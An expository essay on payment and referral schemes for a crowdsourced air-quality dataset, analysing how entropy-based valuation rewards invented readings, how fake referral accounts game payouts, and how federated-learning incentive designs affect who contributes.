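An ordinary Shapley value discourages invitations. If Mina and Jonas hold the same data, each gets half of its value, so Mina earns twice as much if she never tells Jonas about the project. A modified version divides people into layers by distance from the buyer. It calculates Shapley values in the nearest layer first, and people further away earn money only for what they add to the data from nearer layers. In this example, Mina gets the full value whether or not she invites Jonas. A second payment rewards her for any new data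 that her recruits and their recruits supply, and it shrinks by at least half with each step along the chain of referrals.

The value of a dataset can come from its information entropy, which measures how varied the data are. If $q_c$ is the share of readings in class $c$, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_c q_c \log_2 q_c$$

The formula does not depend on whether the labels are true. Suppose a street already has ten readings, five clean and five unhealthy. The air is now unhealthy, and two people each offer ten more readings. The table shows what happens if the project accepts only one offer.

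| Offer | Readings afterwards | Entropy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 clean, 5 unhealthy | 1.00 | |
| Ben's ten true readings, all unhealthy | 5 clean, 15 unhealthy | 0.81 | −0.19 |
| Jonas's ten invented readings, all moderate | 5 clean, 10 moderate, 5 unhealthy | 1.50 | +0.50 |

Jonas's invented data look valuable, and Ben's honest data appear to make the collection worse. Entropy also fails Zhang and colleagues' own requirement that additional data never lower a dataset's value, since Ben's readings lower the entropy. Their proof that people do best by being truthful covers only people who withhold data or invitations, not people who make data up.

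The experiments do not address this problem either. They simulated 15 people with randomly assigned data and compared how much data each payment rule collected and what it cost. The settings also fell outside the range for which the researchers prove that the buyer never pays more than the data are worth, and the formula then allows payments of up to 1.1 times that value.

In federated learning, the phone would have to report how many readings it holds in each class, so a contributor who controls the app could claim a varied dataset without inventing any readings. It would be safer to pay for unusual data only after comparing it with readings from a monitoring station or an independent contributor.

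### Fake names in the referral chain

Referral payments can reward people for recruiting themselves. In the balloon chain, Leo could open a second account, invite it and report the balloon from there. The second account would get 2,000 dollars and the first 1,000, so Leo would earn 3,000 instead of 2,000. Chloe, Jonas and Mina, who recruited honestly, would each lose half their payment, with Chloe's falling from 1,000 dollars to 500. The total would still be below 4,000 dollars, within the organiser's budget.

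Zhang and colleagues' rule has the same weakness, and they leave the problem of false names to future work. At the rule's most generous settings, Jonas could earn 50% more by supplying his data through a fake recruit, if nobody closer to the buyer held the same data.

Taking the recruiter's share out of the recruit's pay does not solve the problem. Suppose Leo earns two euros and must pass a quarter of it to Chloe, who recruited him, which leaves him with 1.50. If he uses two accounts, the second earns the two euros and passes 50 cents to the first, which passes a quarter of that to Chloe. Leo then keeps about 1.88 euros.

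Zhang and colleagues mention two earlier designs that deal with false names. Emek and colleagues' design, for marketing schemes, requires everyone in the chain to buy the product, so a fake recruit costs money. Shen and colleagues' design does not guarantee that people will invite all their contacts, which matters to a project that is meant to grow.

The air-quality project could ask for a refundable deposit, as Bouchiha and Blanc's system can. Suppose a fake account earns its owner three euros, two for contributing and one for the referral, and the project discovers a quarter of fake accounts before paying them. The deposit would have to exceed nine euros to make fake accounts unprofitable on average. That is a lot to ask of a friend who expects to earn two euros, especially if the project might wrongly accuse honest people.

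Not paying for referrals would remove the extra profit from self-recruitment, although fake accounts could still collect the payment for contributing. This may be the best choice for a group of forty, since Mina might well invite a few friends without being paid. A larger project that depends on long referral chains would lose more recruits and have more reason to spend money on checking identities.

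### Who joins, and with what data

Payment also affects how much honest people contribute. In *FACT or Fiction*, Bornstein, Mohamed and colleagues (2024) calculate how many examples a selfish participant would provide if each one costs something to collect. If Chloe would collect 100 examples to train a model alone, and the other participants already provide at least 100, her best choice is to provide none and use the shared model. They propose a scheme that charges participants who contribute less data than they would use to train alone, and makes it unprofitable to lie about costs.

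FACT assumes that participants hold similar data, do not collude and want a good model. Friends can easily collude by telling each other their costs, and a saboteur does not want a good model. FACT may discourage laziness, but it was not designed to stop poisoning.

More contributors do not always improve the model, even if everyone is honest. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Federated Learning with Non-Monotonic Network Effects*, derive a formula for the error of a simple linear model on new data. If each of $K$ participants has $D$ examples, it becomes

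$$\varepsilon = \sigma^2 + \frac{1}{K}\left(\frac{d\gamma^2}{D} - \sigma^2\right)$$

where $\sigma^2$ measures how much the participants' data differ, $\gamma^2$ is the noise in the labels and $d$ is the number of features. Suppose $\sigma^2$ is 1 and $d\gamma^2$ is 200. With 100 examples each, going from one participant to ten lowers the error from 2.00 to 1.10. With 400 examples each, it raises the error from 0.50 to 0.95, because people with that much data would do better with models of their own.

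Li and colleagues therefore let people buy the finished model instead of helping to train it, and use the money to reward useful participants. People who contribute little may have to pay to take part. In experiments on real devices, this raised the total benefit to everyone involved by up to 352% compared with existing methods. But the formula assigns the same noise level to everyone's labels, so it does not distinguish a careful contributor from a careless one with the same number of examples.

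The people who stay away may be the ones with unusual data. Yi, Niu and Wei (2025), in *Incentive Analysis for Agent Participation in Federated Learning*, study a setting in which people join only if the shared model serves them at least as well as one they train alone. They arrange people in a line by the average of their data, with a fixed gap between neighbours. In any stable outcome where someone joins, those who join are next to each other in the line. With 25 people and one set of values from the paper, 15 join if the gap is 1 and 7 join if it is 2.

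If the air-quality project starts with friends who live beside the park, people with similar readings have the most reason to join them. People near the ring road may stay out because the model seems useless to them, even though the project lacks their readings. Paying more for readings from the ring road could bring them in, but it would also give people beside the park a reason to pretend they had been there.
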